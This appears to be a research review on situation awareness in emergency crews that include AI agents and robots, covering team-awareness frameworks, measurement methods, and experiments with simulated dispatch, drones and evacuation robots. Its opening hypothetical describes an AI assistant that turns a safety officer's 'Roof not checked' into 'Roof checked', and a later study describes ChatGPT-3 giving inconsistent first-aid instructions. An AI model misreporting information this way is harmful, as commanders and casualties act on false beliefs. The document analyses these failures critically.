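
The argument was easier to leave unresolved when equipment only displayed readings, as a gas analyser does, but software can now write messages too. Suppose an AI assistant listens to the radio and sends the commander a written summary every minute. The safety officer says, "Roof not checked since the picture froze," and the assistant shortens this to "Roof checked."

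The log now records a message sent, received and acted on. A researcher drawing the network would add a link between the safety officer and the commander, and one who only counted messages would conclude that the team coordinated well. But the commander's belief is false, and the assistant may have no model of the roof with which to catch the mistake. A tired human dispatcher could make the same mistake, but a dispatcher who understands the fire has some chance of noticing that the message makes no sense.

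In her reply, Endsley argued that awareness could be in an artefact only if the artefact were a cognizant and independent decision maker. That excludes the gas analyser, but people could reasonably disagree about a drone that plans its own search. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends her team model to AI agents and identifies aligning human and AI-generated awareness as a new difficulty. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, think AI strengthens the case for the distributed account, because an AI member is partly an artefact and partly a teammate.

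ATSA is an attempt to combine the accounts. It starts from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's idea of the perceptual cycle, in which people's expectations guide where they look, and what they find changes their expectations. In ATSA, every member, human or AI, has a cycle in which a mental model leads to action, action explores or changes the world, and information from the world updates the model. The team has a cycle with the same structure, with "teaming understanding" in place of the mental model and "teaming control", which covers who does which task and who has authority over it, in place of action. A "transactive part", borrowed from the distributed account, carries beliefs and actions between each member and the team. ATSA keeps Endsley's three levels as stages of teaming understanding.

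The framework also ranks information by priority, from what a person is currently attending to down to what is only in long-term memory. This helps explain the first 20 seconds of the drone trial. The alert had reached the pilot's controller, but he was attending to something else, so the team's understanding hadn't changed. Gao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a driver is watching a film while the car drives itself. He misses the car's warning at first, and by the time he notices it, the system may already be predicting what the hazard will do.

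ATSA remains a proposal. Gao and colleagues call for experiments to validate it, but say these first need a practical way to measure team awareness during the work. They suggest adding the framework's categories to SAGAT questions. They also want to build on CAST, which they think comes close but doesn't capture what happens within each cycle of coordination.

Their account of teaming understanding has a more basic problem, because it requires the people and the AI to reach a consensus about the team, the task and how they communicate. The operator and the commander agreed that the hot patch had stopped growing, and a test of consensus alone would give them credit for agreeing, whether or not they were right. Any ATSA measure therefore needs a separate check against ground truth. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later chapter by the same researchers,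 considers relationships alongside cognition, control and transaction, and says that humans must lead the team.

### Radio traffic, eye movements and brain signals

SAGAT measures awareness at a few moments, and CAST needs a staged obstacle. Radio traffic, eye movements and brain activity are attractive because researchers could in principle record them throughout an incident.

Communication is the easiest to collect, since many control rooms already record the radio. Gao and colleagues describe a tool called REFLECT that maps who speaks to whom as a team works. They note that the map doesn't capture unspoken communication or distinguish a request from an order. It would miss the firefighter's pause in the doorway. The amount of talk is also hard to interpret, because silence on the radio can mean that an experienced crew has no need to speak or that a lost crew can't get through.

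A full transcript is better, but it doesn't show whether a message such as "the roof is holding" was true. In a training building, the instructor can mark each message true or false against the script as it arrives. If the commander radios "roof clear" at 12:40, he is describing the frozen picture correctly but is wrong about the roof. After a real fire, the marking has to wait for the investigators, and some messages will never be marked.

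An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. In the drone trial, a commander who checks an old picture of the roof on the tablet every ten seconds might appear to be monitoring the roof very well. Research on inattentional blindness has also found that people can look straight at something and fail to notice it. A commander who hears about the smoke by radio may never look at the roof, yet know more about it than someone who stares at the screen.

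Brain and body sensors are a less direct measure of awareness. Ockerman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cognitive Aspects of Command and Control*, mention earlier studies that used physiological sensors to assess workload and awareness objectively. These measures are objective in that people don't rate themselves, but that doesn't mean anyone has compared their beliefs with the scene. A brain signal may help show that a commander is overloaded or paying attention, but a calm, attentive commander who is wrong about the scene could produce much the same signal as one who is right.

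Recording two people at once with EEG (electrodes on the scalp), as Spenceley and Mehta did, could show whether their brain activity rises and falls together. If it does, the cause might be that they understand the fire in the same way, or that they are both watching the same frozen picture.

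## Are crews with AI or robot members more or less aware than all-human crews?

Few researchers have compared the awareness of all-human crews with that of crews in which a machine replaces one person, and their results conflict. In one simulation the crews with a machine member were far more aware, and in another they were less aware. In the simulation most like a fire search, nobody measured awareness directly.

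*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) collected 54 experiments on human-AI teams from papers that appeared before April 2025. In 34 of them, the team was one person and one AI system. Only five concerned disaster response, all in Minecraft or another simulation, and only two of those five had teams with more than one person. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also used a Minecraft search-and-rescue game in its ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), but its AI agents advised human teams, so the results can show whether advice helps a crew but not what happens when a machine takes over one member's job.

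### A city with emergencies on a map

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) used NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three players run the hazmat, police and fire services of a fictional city. Each player can send out three types of unit. A tanker collision, for instance, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Some events need their units in a particular order, and every event expires if help takes too long.

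Sixty people recruited online made up ten all-human teams, ten teams of two people and one AI agent, and ten teams of one person and two agents. Another ten teams consisted only of agents. The agents had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) over 200,000 iterations of the simulation. They received the whole state of the city as a grid, with the position of every event and unit, but couldn't send messages. The people read a page of instructions with short videos and then played five rounds of five minutes.

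Mixed teams had higher team awareness than all-human teams. Their awareness was within about 1% of that of AI-only teams, and the difference was not significant. Mixed teams scored about twice as high as all-human teams and about 17% lower than AI-only teams. The abstract ranks the AI-only teams first, but this is true only of the score.

The awareness measure gives a team up to five points based on how its units arrive, without asking players what they knew. Up to three points are for sequencing, which is the share of units sent that were correct, multiplied by the number the event required. If a team sends four units to the tanker collision, which requires three, and three of the four are correct, it scores 3/4 × 3 = 2.25. The other two points are for synchronicity, and a team loses them as the gap between the first and last arrival grows.

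This makes awareness and performance almost the same thing, as McNeese and colleagues acknowledge, because a team can't do well on either unless its units reach the events. A team could also do well without much understanding. The researchers suggest that people may have scored higher by following the AI's lead. A police player who watches the map and sends a car wherever the AI's chemical truck is going will often arrive on time and earn the points without having read what the emergency is. Under Endsley's definition, that player lacks awareness the job requires. Following the agent also works only as long as the agent is right, as this one nearly always was.

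Players in mixed teams felt little sense of being part of a team. All-human teams scored 74.82 out of 100 on a survey of perceived team cognition, meaning how far people thought their team shared knowledge, trust and an understanding of roles. Teams with one agent scored 43.78, and teams with two scored 43. (The abstract gives the drop as 58%, but 43 is about 58% of 74.82, so the drop is about 42%.) Part of the gap was inevitable, because one item asked whether teammates "consistently demonstrate effective listening skills" and the agents couldn't send or receive messages.

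McNeese and colleagues conclude that perceived team cognition did not predict performance, contrary to earlier research, but their regression linked it to lower scores. The regression pooled the three kinds of team, and the all-human teams had both the highest perceived team cognition and the worst results, so the link may mostly reflect the difference between the groups. It can't show whether all-human teams with higher perceived team cognition did better than other all-human teams.

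### A drone with a machine pilot

The other main line of research used a machine that could talk. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulated drone with a crew of three who photograph targets on 40-minute missions. The navigator gives the pilot the details of the next target. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good. The crew has to complete these steps in order and on time.

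The US Air Force's research laboratory built a "synthetic teammate" to act as the pilot. It ran on ACT-R, a software architecture that imitates human memory, vision and movement, and had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It communicated by text chat and could handle spelling mistakes. The researchers moved every crew from voice to text, partly because the software handled text better, so the all-human crews in these experiments also typed to each other, unlike firefighters, who talk.

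The synthetic pilot scored 889 across 120 test runs with simple software agents as partners, while people in the pilot's role averaged 767. Cooke and colleagues still predicted that it would do better independently than as a team player. They expected it to send and request information at the wrong times, give its teammates little back-up, and treat them all alike.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews with the synthetic pilot, ten with an inexperienced human pilot, and ten with an experimenter as pilot. Over a whole mission, the crews with the synthetic pilot did as well as those with the novice, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. The crews with the experimenter did better than both on the other measures.

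The difference in awareness appeared when something unexpected happened. In *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) used CAST with an unplanned new target as the roadblock. Crews with the synthetic pilot had significantly lower CAST scores than all-human crews, which Demir and colleagues attributed to poor anticipation. Members of a good crew send information before anyone asks (pushing) instead of relying on requests (pulling).

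Pulling information, or asking for it, fails in the situations that matter most in a fire. In the drone exercise at the shop, the commander had no reason to ask about the frozen picture because his screen looked normal. He could learn about the problem only if the pilot told him without being asked.

Both papers describe 30 crews, ten of each kind, in the same simulator, so they are probably two analyses of one experiment and should not count as independent evidence. The abstracts give the direction of the differences but not their size.

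The experimenter crews may be the most useful part of this research because they suggest that good timing matters more than fluent language for a machine teammate. The experimenter followed a script that imitated a synthetic teammate, with a limited range of messages, but gave and requested information at the right time. These crews beat the ones with a novice human pilot, who could type anything. This doesn't prove that timing made the difference, because the experimenter also knew the job much better than the novices did.

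### A robot navigator in a virtual search

The experiment closest to the two firefighters in the corridor is Spenceley and Mehta's virtual search in *When robots reshape teams*. Two participants searched a simulated building for 16 victims, with some areas in flames and toxic gas near the fires. The mission commander logged the victims, and the safety officer reported whether rooms were safe to enter. A navigator directed them towards the victims, but only when one of them asked, "Navigator, do you have any suggestions?"

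Each team did five three-minute searches with a human navigator and five with a robot. The human navigator was a researcher posing as a participant. Another researcher, behind a curtain, controlled the robot by choosing from a list of recorded instructions, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Both navigators gave the same prompts, so any difference in the results should come from how people behave around a robot, not from the information it gave them.

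Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.18). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 1.3 fewer victims with the robot to about 0.3 more. The experiment was too small to rule out teams finding 1.3 fewer victims out of 4.7 with the robot, which would be serious in a real search.

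Teams also halted for longer with the robot, an average of 6.16 seconds against 1.02. It's unclear what happened in those seconds, because the paper defines the measure in two nearly opposite ways. The methods section defines it as time when the team stopped communicating, and the results section as time when the team stopped moving in order to discuss what to do next. The standard deviation with the robot was 8.57 seconds, larger than the mean, so a few teams probably account for much of the difference.

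The commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator (p = 0.01), although it gave the same help. The safety officers, who dealt with it less, showed no significant difference, and neither role reported a change in mental effort or in trust in the team as a whole. Before the experiment, the participants spent five to ten minutes planning an imaginary picnic with the person who would be their human navigator, but not with the robot. The commanders may therefore have trusted the human more because they had already met.

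The experiment did not measure situation awareness directly. The closest measure was the number of hazard reports from the safety officers, which did not differ significantly between the two conditions. However, the researchers used this count to gauge engagement, not the accuracy of the reports. The brain recordings, the paper's main subject, are not a substitute for a direct measure. The two participants' brain activity was slightly more synchronised in the robot condition at a few electrodes, and teams with higher synchrony found fewer victims. This fits the earlier doubt about whether synchronised brain activity means a shared understanding of the fire.

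The researchers also did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that the research was exploratory. This matters for the synchrony results, which cover 32 electrodes, four frequency bands and a combined band. If the researchers tested every electrode in every band, they ran 160 tests and would get about eight significant results by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold, more than the six they report. The sample size is also uncertain. The paper gives 42 participants in 21 teams in one place and 22 teams in the abstract, while its breakdown by sex (four all-female, seven all-male and eleven mixed teams) adds up to 22.

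### Why the results conflict

The NeoCITIES results show that human-machine teams do not always do worse than all-human teams, so *When robots reshape teams* overstates the evidence when it says they are "consistently reported" to have worse information processing, situation awareness and performance. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the result.

| Experiment | Machine | How it communicated | Who it was compared with | What counted as awareness | Mixed teams compared with all-human |
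|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City emergencies, McNeese and colleagues | Trained agent that saw the whole city | Not at all | Online recruits with brief training | Order and timing of units | Higher |
| Drone photographs, Demir and colleagues | Rule-based model of a pilot | Limited text chat | A novice pilot, or an experimenter | CAST | Lower |
| Building search, *When robots reshape teams* | Hidden person with a script | Speech, when asked | A researcher giving the same directions | Nothing | Unknown |

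The biggest difference between the two tasks is probably where the information was. In NeoCITIES everything the team needed was on the screen, and the agent received it all without having to ask anyone. A fast machine has an advantage there, and its silence does little harm. In the drone task, the navigator and photographer each had something the pilot needed, so a pilot who was slow to ask for information or share it held up the other two. Hughes and Habli distinguish teams whose members contribute without interacting from teams whose members go back and forth or work as a single unit. NeoCITIES is nearer the first kind, because players could succeed mostly by sending their own units to the right place, and the drone crew is nearer the second. Hughes and Habli also warn that rescue simulations can look alike but involve quite different work, since some teams allocate rescuers and others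 carry out the rescue. A dispatcher across town allocates rescuers, while the search crew at the shop carries out the rescue.

Task difficulty also matters. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed human-AI teams overall (p = 0.0001), but the difference was not significant on easy tasks (p = 0.44). The paper's explanation is that hard tasks demand more coordination and mental effort, which makes it harder to fit an AI agent into the team's work. All-human teams also gained more from experience. The study measured performance, not awareness, but it suggests that a demonstration on a simple exercise could mislead a fire service about how well a human-AI team would handle harder tasks.

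The choice of humans for comparison matters as much. The NeoCITIES agent had practised the game extensively, while the human teams had an introduction and 25 minutes of play, so the result shows that a highly trained agent outperforms beginners. The gap might well have been smaller against experienced dispatchers. In the drone experiment, the same synthetic pilot looked adequate beside a novice and poor beside an expert. None of these studies compares a machine with a firefighter who has worked with the same crew for ten years.

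Differences in how awareness is defined push the results further apart. Suppose a dispatch program that sees every vehicle in the city sends a second engine and an ambulance to the shop, and they arrive together. This would get full marks on the NeoCITIES measure. But the incident commander may have no idea why the engine has come, and may have meant to send its crew round the back. A SAGAT test would reveal this, because he would have to say where he expected the engine to go. CAST would probably reveal it only if the instructor staged an obstacle that depended on that knowledge. The NeoCITIES measure therefore favours a machine with complete data and fast reactions, whereas CAST penalises a machine that doesn't share its information. Neither bias is a mistake, but a fire service should know which one its chosen measure has.

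The machine also has to be predictable. The National Academies committee argued that human-AI teams won't outperform people or AI working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The NeoCITIES agent met at least the predictability condition, because it simply sent the right units to events as they came up. An agent that has to see through a dirty lens in a burning building will be much harder to predict.

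All three experiments also gave the machine a role that a person could have filled, which is a limitation, particularly for robots. Spenceley and Mehta deliberately made the robot no better than the human. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of having a robot on the team. At the shop, though, nobody would have been looking at the ceiling without the robot. A crew that halts for five more seconds because of a robot might still be better informed than a crew without one, but these experiments cannot show whether it is.

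### What the older machines can tell us about newer ones

In 2021, McNeese and colleagues wrote that AI teammates often didn't communicate in words because language processing was unreliable. That reason has largely gone, since current systems can follow a conversation and write a clear message. We can therefore learn little from the results on silent agents about crews whose AI member can speak. The low scores for perceived team cognition would probably rise if the agent could chat, though it's less clear that anyone would be better informed.

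*Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how a talking AI teammate affects people's judgement. In the study, 25 people with no first aid training treated a mannequin bleeding from the shoulder while ChatGPT-3 acted as the emergency call taker. Evaluators scored the first aid from 1 to 5. Only five people scored 3 or more, and only those five controlled the bleeding. ChatGPT-3 gave inconsistent instructions, telling 96% of participants to apply pressure but only 72% to maintain it.

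The participants didn't notice. Those who failed rated their trust in the software at 18.6 out of 25 on average, and those who succeeded rated it at 18. Their confidence in themselves was also almost identical. Nobody gave the software a command, and only 11% of what people said to it included a question. In one session the software asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing. The caller answered no, but the software moved on to the wound and later told the caller to keep monitoring the victim's breathing.

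Grace and colleagues used a much weaker model than those available now, did not compare it with a human call taker, and did not measure awareness. Newer models would probably give more consistent instructions. The finding that people followed a confident voice and rated it highly, whether or not it had helped, may be more durable. People's feelings about the machine were a poor guide to how the team was doing in both studies, since they played well in NeoCITIES with a teammate they didn't feel close to and badly here with one they trusted.

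The Wizard of Oz results may also stay relevant as software improves, because software limits in 2016 or 2021 did not cause them. The commanders in the virtual search trusted the robot less simply because they knew it was a robot, or perhaps because of the missing picnic. But the script made the robot wait for a question, whereas a current system that could see the commander heading for a room in flames could speak up without being asked. The drone experiments suggest that such warnings would help a crew if they were timely and correct.

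## Why do people lose track of the machine or of the danger around them?

The robot operator at the shop could miss the spreading hot patch without being careless. The software may have taken over so much of his job that he no longer works out what the images mean. The ceiling may be outside the camera's view, or the image may be old. Researchers have studied most of these causes in cockpits, control rooms and simulators, but few in conditions like those of a fire.

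### Out of the loop

An operator who drives a robot himself has to choose a way around every shelf, so he has to know where the shelf is and how hot the air is beyond it. If software chooses the route and he steps in only when something goes wrong, he sees the same images but no longer has to piece them together. If the robot then jams against a fallen beam and returns control to him, he first has to work out which corner it is in and which way it is facing, while the fire keeps growing. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

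In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, software that applies rules to recommend a choice. Depending on the condition, the system did none, some or all of the deciding. After it failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Automation had weakened people's comprehension of the situation but not their perception of it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. The amount of awareness people lost depended greatly on how much control they kept.

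Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible error about the autopilot's mode. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at a normal approach speed is only about a quarter of that rate. A fire crew could make a similar mistake with a robot that has two modes, expecting it to hold its water shield in place if the radio link fails when somebody has set it to drive back to the door.

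Both the experiment and the crash come from outside emergency work. The mechanism probably carries over, because it depends on the person's task and not on the machine's purpose. The size of the effect may differ.

### Does more automation always mean less awareness?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. As machines did more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely once a machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. This suggests that software that decides which hot spot to spray first is a greater risk for a fire service than software that only marks hot spots.

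Not all studies find that automation reduces awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the computer chose between options. Perhaps making those choices takes attention away from the situation. Automating the physical part of the task helped while everything worked but hurt recovery when the automation failed. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning found that professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator did not show the expected trade-off. The operators' experience may have protected them. Studies of professionals also tend to be small because participants are scarce, so they can miss a modest loss.

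Part of the confusion comes from the word "capable", which can mean that a machine does more of the job or that it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a robot checks 100 rooms and wrongly clears ten, and an alert operator catches eight of those errors. A better robot wrongly clears only two rooms, but its operator has stopped checking and catches neither error. Both teams miss two dangerous rooms, although the second operator's awareness has collapsed. Testing only the robot or only the operator would be misleading, because the robot makes a fifth as many errors while the operator no longer catches any.

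People probably lose awareness when a machine takes over the work that kept them informed and gives them nothing to replace it, so more capable automation need not always lower awareness. The National Academies committee doesn't expect a supervisor to catch a very fast machine's errors before they happen. At best, the supervisor can switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards.

### What the camera leaves out

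A person standing in the storeroom can glance up, but the robot's operator sees only what fits in the frame. If the camera sits 40 centimetres above the floor, points straight ahead and covers 45 degrees from top to bottom, the upper edge of the picture rises at 22.5 degrees. Under a ceiling 2.5 metres high, the ceiling enters the picture only (2.5 − 0.4) / tan 22.5°, or about five metres, ahead of the robot, so the operator can't see a hot patch directly above it. He can tilt the camera up, but then he can't see the floor.

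The picture also doesn't show scale. A 40-centimetre gap one metre away looks as wide as an 80-centimetre gap two metres away, so the operator may drive into a gap that the robot can't fit through. A camera fixed to the robot's body tilts with it, so a steep ramp of rubble can look like level ground.

Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2003) wrote in *Experiments with Attitude* that teleoperated robots often roll over, sometimes without the operator realising. They had people drive a simulated robot over rough ground, indoors and out. Drivers finished sooner and chose better paths when the camera picture stayed aligned with gravity than when a separate instrument showed the tilt. The experiment measured driving, so it is only indirect evidence that the aligned picture made drivers more aware of the robot's tilt. Although the robot was simulated, rescue robot operators have reported similar trouble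 in the field.

### Attention taken by a screen

Suppose a firefighter on the shop's stairs feels his tablet buzz and looks down for three seconds to read that the robot has found a possible victim. Meanwhile, smoke starts to push through the gap under a door beside him. The message may be correct and useful, but he misses the smoke because he is reading it.

Showing messages inside a firefighter's mask wouldn't necessarily help them stay aware of the danger around them. In a NASA flight simulator in 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price had airline pilots land with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the view ahead. Some pilots never noticed an aircraft blocking the runway, although it was clearly visible behind the data.

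That evidence comes from aviation, and conditions in a burning building could make the problem better or worse. A firefighter can also hear and feel heat, and works beside a partner who may notice what he misses, but fear may narrow his attention further. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues leave open whether arousal causes a "tunnel vision" in which people overlook exit signs. They have built a virtual-reality test with eye tracking that could help to answer the question.

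### Several robots at once

Computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Let NT be the time a robot can work before it needs attention again (neglect time), and IT the time the operator spends on it at each visit (interaction time):

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can search alone for 40 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can manage, is 40/20 + 1 = 3. The operator spends 20 seconds with each robot in turn, and by the time he has finished with the third, the first needs him again. But he also has to remember which room the robot is in and which way it is facing. If that takes ten seconds at each visit, each visit takes 30 seconds and the fan-out drops to 2.3, so he can manage two.

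The formula predicts whether the robots will stay busy, not whether anyone understands what is happening in the building. Even in the simple case with three robots, each camera feed goes unwatched for 40 seconds of every minute. The operator can also miss a danger that no single feed shows. If one camera shows heat under the corridor floor and another shows the crew in the corridor, the operator has to connect the two while both images change.

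Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, tested this in a simulated search for disaster victims. When people had to both direct the robots' routes and operate their cameras, they performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve than with eight. Their workload rose with each increase. This task is closer to emergency work than the cockpit studies, although the robots were simulated and the study measured performance, not awareness. The result doesn't show that fire crews can manage eight robots, because the participants didn't also have to watch a burning building and answer a radio.

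### Old information that looks current

The frozen picture at the shop was dangerous because it looked exactly like a live one. An outdated position marker on the commander's map poses the same danger. If the two firefighters crawl at 0.3 metres per second and the marker last moved 40 seconds ago, they may be anywhere within 12 metres of it, but the screen still shows a sharp dot in one room.

Maps made before the emergency can be worse, because they are never updated. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, point out that earthquake damage can make a robot's navigation map unusable. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes the worst case as a robot that leads people to an exit that no longer exists, and recommends testing such robots every year, like other emergency equipment.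 An annual test would catch earlier changes to the building, such as a bricked-up door, but not an exit blocked by a collapse during the emergency.

People can also lose track of danger without a machine being the cause. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told evacuees to return to their desks. Pak and Mostafavi (2025), in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience*, list late recognition of damage and contradictory information among the obstacles that reviews of past disasters often cite. They also warn agencies against relying on forecasts that have quickly gone out of date. Their perspective paper reports no new measurements.

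Much depends on whether people know that a link has failed. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which each participant did a mock safety check of a building after a fire, working with two robots that hidden people controlled. In half of the trials, communications failed for three minutes. Participants who called a robot during that time saw the message "Robot is unavailable", so they knew they had lost its help. The operator with the frozen image had no such message.

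### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech published the best-known experiment on misplaced trust in a fire, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, which studied building occupants rather than a fire crew. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

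The volunteers then read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave by the marked door they had come in through.

All 26 participants counted in the main experiment followed the robot, however badly it had guided them before. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room. If the two who stayed are counted as not following the robot, the result is still 26 out of 28.

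Another 16 people took part in smaller variations, in which the robot broke down or made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked door, so 11 of these 16 followed it. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

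The researchers recorded where people walked but did not measure what they knew. A volunteer may have seen the exit sign and followed the robot anyway. The marked door lay along the smoke-filled hallway, so the back exit may have looked like the better choice no matter who recommended it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* raises other explanations, including that the volunteers felt no real danger or were being polite. The finding is strong evidence that people will follow a robot that has recently failed, but weaker evidence that following it made them lose situation awareness.

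Later experiments have changed the design too much to count as replications. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, also surprised people with a smoke alarm in a real office. Twelve out of 14 followed a remotely driven robot to a more distant, unfamiliar exit. This is close to the 2016 rate, but this robot had made no mistakes beforehand.

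An online simulation gave almost the opposite result. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a simulated robot led people to a meeting room in a pointless figure of eight. In the emergency that followed, it pointed to one exit while a crowd of animated characters ran towards another. When the robot gave no message, about 12% of people followed it and 78% followed the crowd. When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44% followed it, although both exits were equally far away.

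The people who got no message came from an earlier experiment, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the participants. A message that gave no real reason ("because I am a robot") persuaded 25% of people, not significantly more than with no message. A long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the escape.

The crowd probably explains much of the difference from 2016, when the robot was the only guide in sight. The setting may matter too. Georgia Tech Research Institute says that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People at a computer know they can't get hurt. But *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment, and that unconvincing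 ones produce doubtful data.

Outside firefighting, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people in a simulation to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians, then gave them a robot's opinion (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*). About two-thirds let the robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, according to the university's summary (UC Merced, *Study*, 2024). The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong.

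None of the people in these experiments were firefighters. Trained crews learn to keep track of their own way out, which should make them harder to mislead. But they also work under heavier stress and in thicker smoke than any of these experiments created, and a crew that can't see the walls may have little except the robot to guide them.

### What the machine doesn't know about the crew

The commander at the shop decides that the two firefighters should leave by the back stairs, and tells them by radio. Everyone on the channel now knows the new plan, but the robot's software doesn't process speech. Its plan still has them leaving by the front stairs, so it drives there and holds its water shield over an empty stairwell. The crew don't know that the robot missed the message, so they may assume that it is protecting them at the back.

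The risk grows when a team forms on the spot, as when neighbouring fire services arrive one after another at a collapsed building. The National Academies committee observes that members of such teams join and leave at different times and need frequent updates. People can catch up by overhearing others and asking questions, but a robot can do so only if somebody has given it a way to receive updates.

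Giving robots speech recognition would solve only part of this, because a robot could recognize the new plan correctly and still act on the old one. In the first aid trial, ChatGPT-3 received the caller's answer about breathing but did not use it.

Training data can also give a machine an inaccurate model of people from the start. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues used their office evacuations to train software that predicts where an evacuee will be a quarter of a second later, based on the recent positions of the person and the robot. They left out the two people who had not followed the robot, so the software learned only from people who followed, although a guide most needs to notice those who turn back. The robot in the online simulation did detect when a participant stopped following, and it then stopped too or moved closer, but it could not tell whether the person had panicked or had seen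 a better exit.

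## What happened to awareness when robots and drones worked with real emergency crews?

The volunteers in the office evacuations and simulated searches dealt with machines that researchers had set up. Rescue crews have also worked with robots in training exercises and at real disasters, sometimes with researchers watching. In an exercise, somebody knows where the victims are, which is rarely true at a disaster. The public record on the machines now entering service consists mostly of statements by fire departments and manufacturers.

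### Listening to robot operators in Miami

The best-known field study followed a 16-hour search and rescue drill in Miami. For the master's thesis *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) analysed what five people said while they drove robots by remote control. Operators who couldn't make sense of the picture asked the people around them for help. The operators talked mostly to match what the camera showed with what somebody already knew, or to decide where to search next. Burke concluded that searching with a robot takes a team, even when only one person drives it. A journal article on the same drill, also called *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), reports that operators spent more time finding out about the robot's state and surroundings than driving it.

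Burke, Murphy and colleagues, in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, published a full version of the coding method the same year. Two to four cameras film the search. One records the robot's view from the operator's control unit and another records the operator, and the researchers synchronise the two videos side by side. Trained raters then label each statement by who says it to whom, what it is about, its grammatical form and its purpose. These invented remarks show how the labels work:

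| Operator's remark | Subject | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's dust on the lens." | Robot's state | Comment | Report |
| "Are we still facing the street?" | Robot's position | Question | Seek information |
| "That pipe must be the one on the plan." | Link to earlier knowledge | Comment | Report |
| "I can't tell which way is up." | Robot's position | Comment | Convey uncertainty |
| "We'll try the left-hand gap next." | Search strategy | Comment | Plan |

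Burke and colleagues take a report as a sign that the operator has perceived and understood something (levels 1 and 2), and a plan as a sign of projection (level 3). Researchers can therefore follow an operator's awareness through a whole search without pausing the search. But the raters don't check whether a statement is true, so a remark that mistakes one pipe for another gets the same labels as a correct one. The method is better at showing what operators struggle to find out than how often they get it right.

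Burke and colleagues also report a field study of 28 operators, in which those with higher awareness ratings performed better. Operators who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the search had higher ratings and found the victim more often. Talking probably helped, since a teammate can notice a shape that the driver has missed. But seeing more could also have led to more talking, because an operator who has just seen something like a hand has more to talk about.

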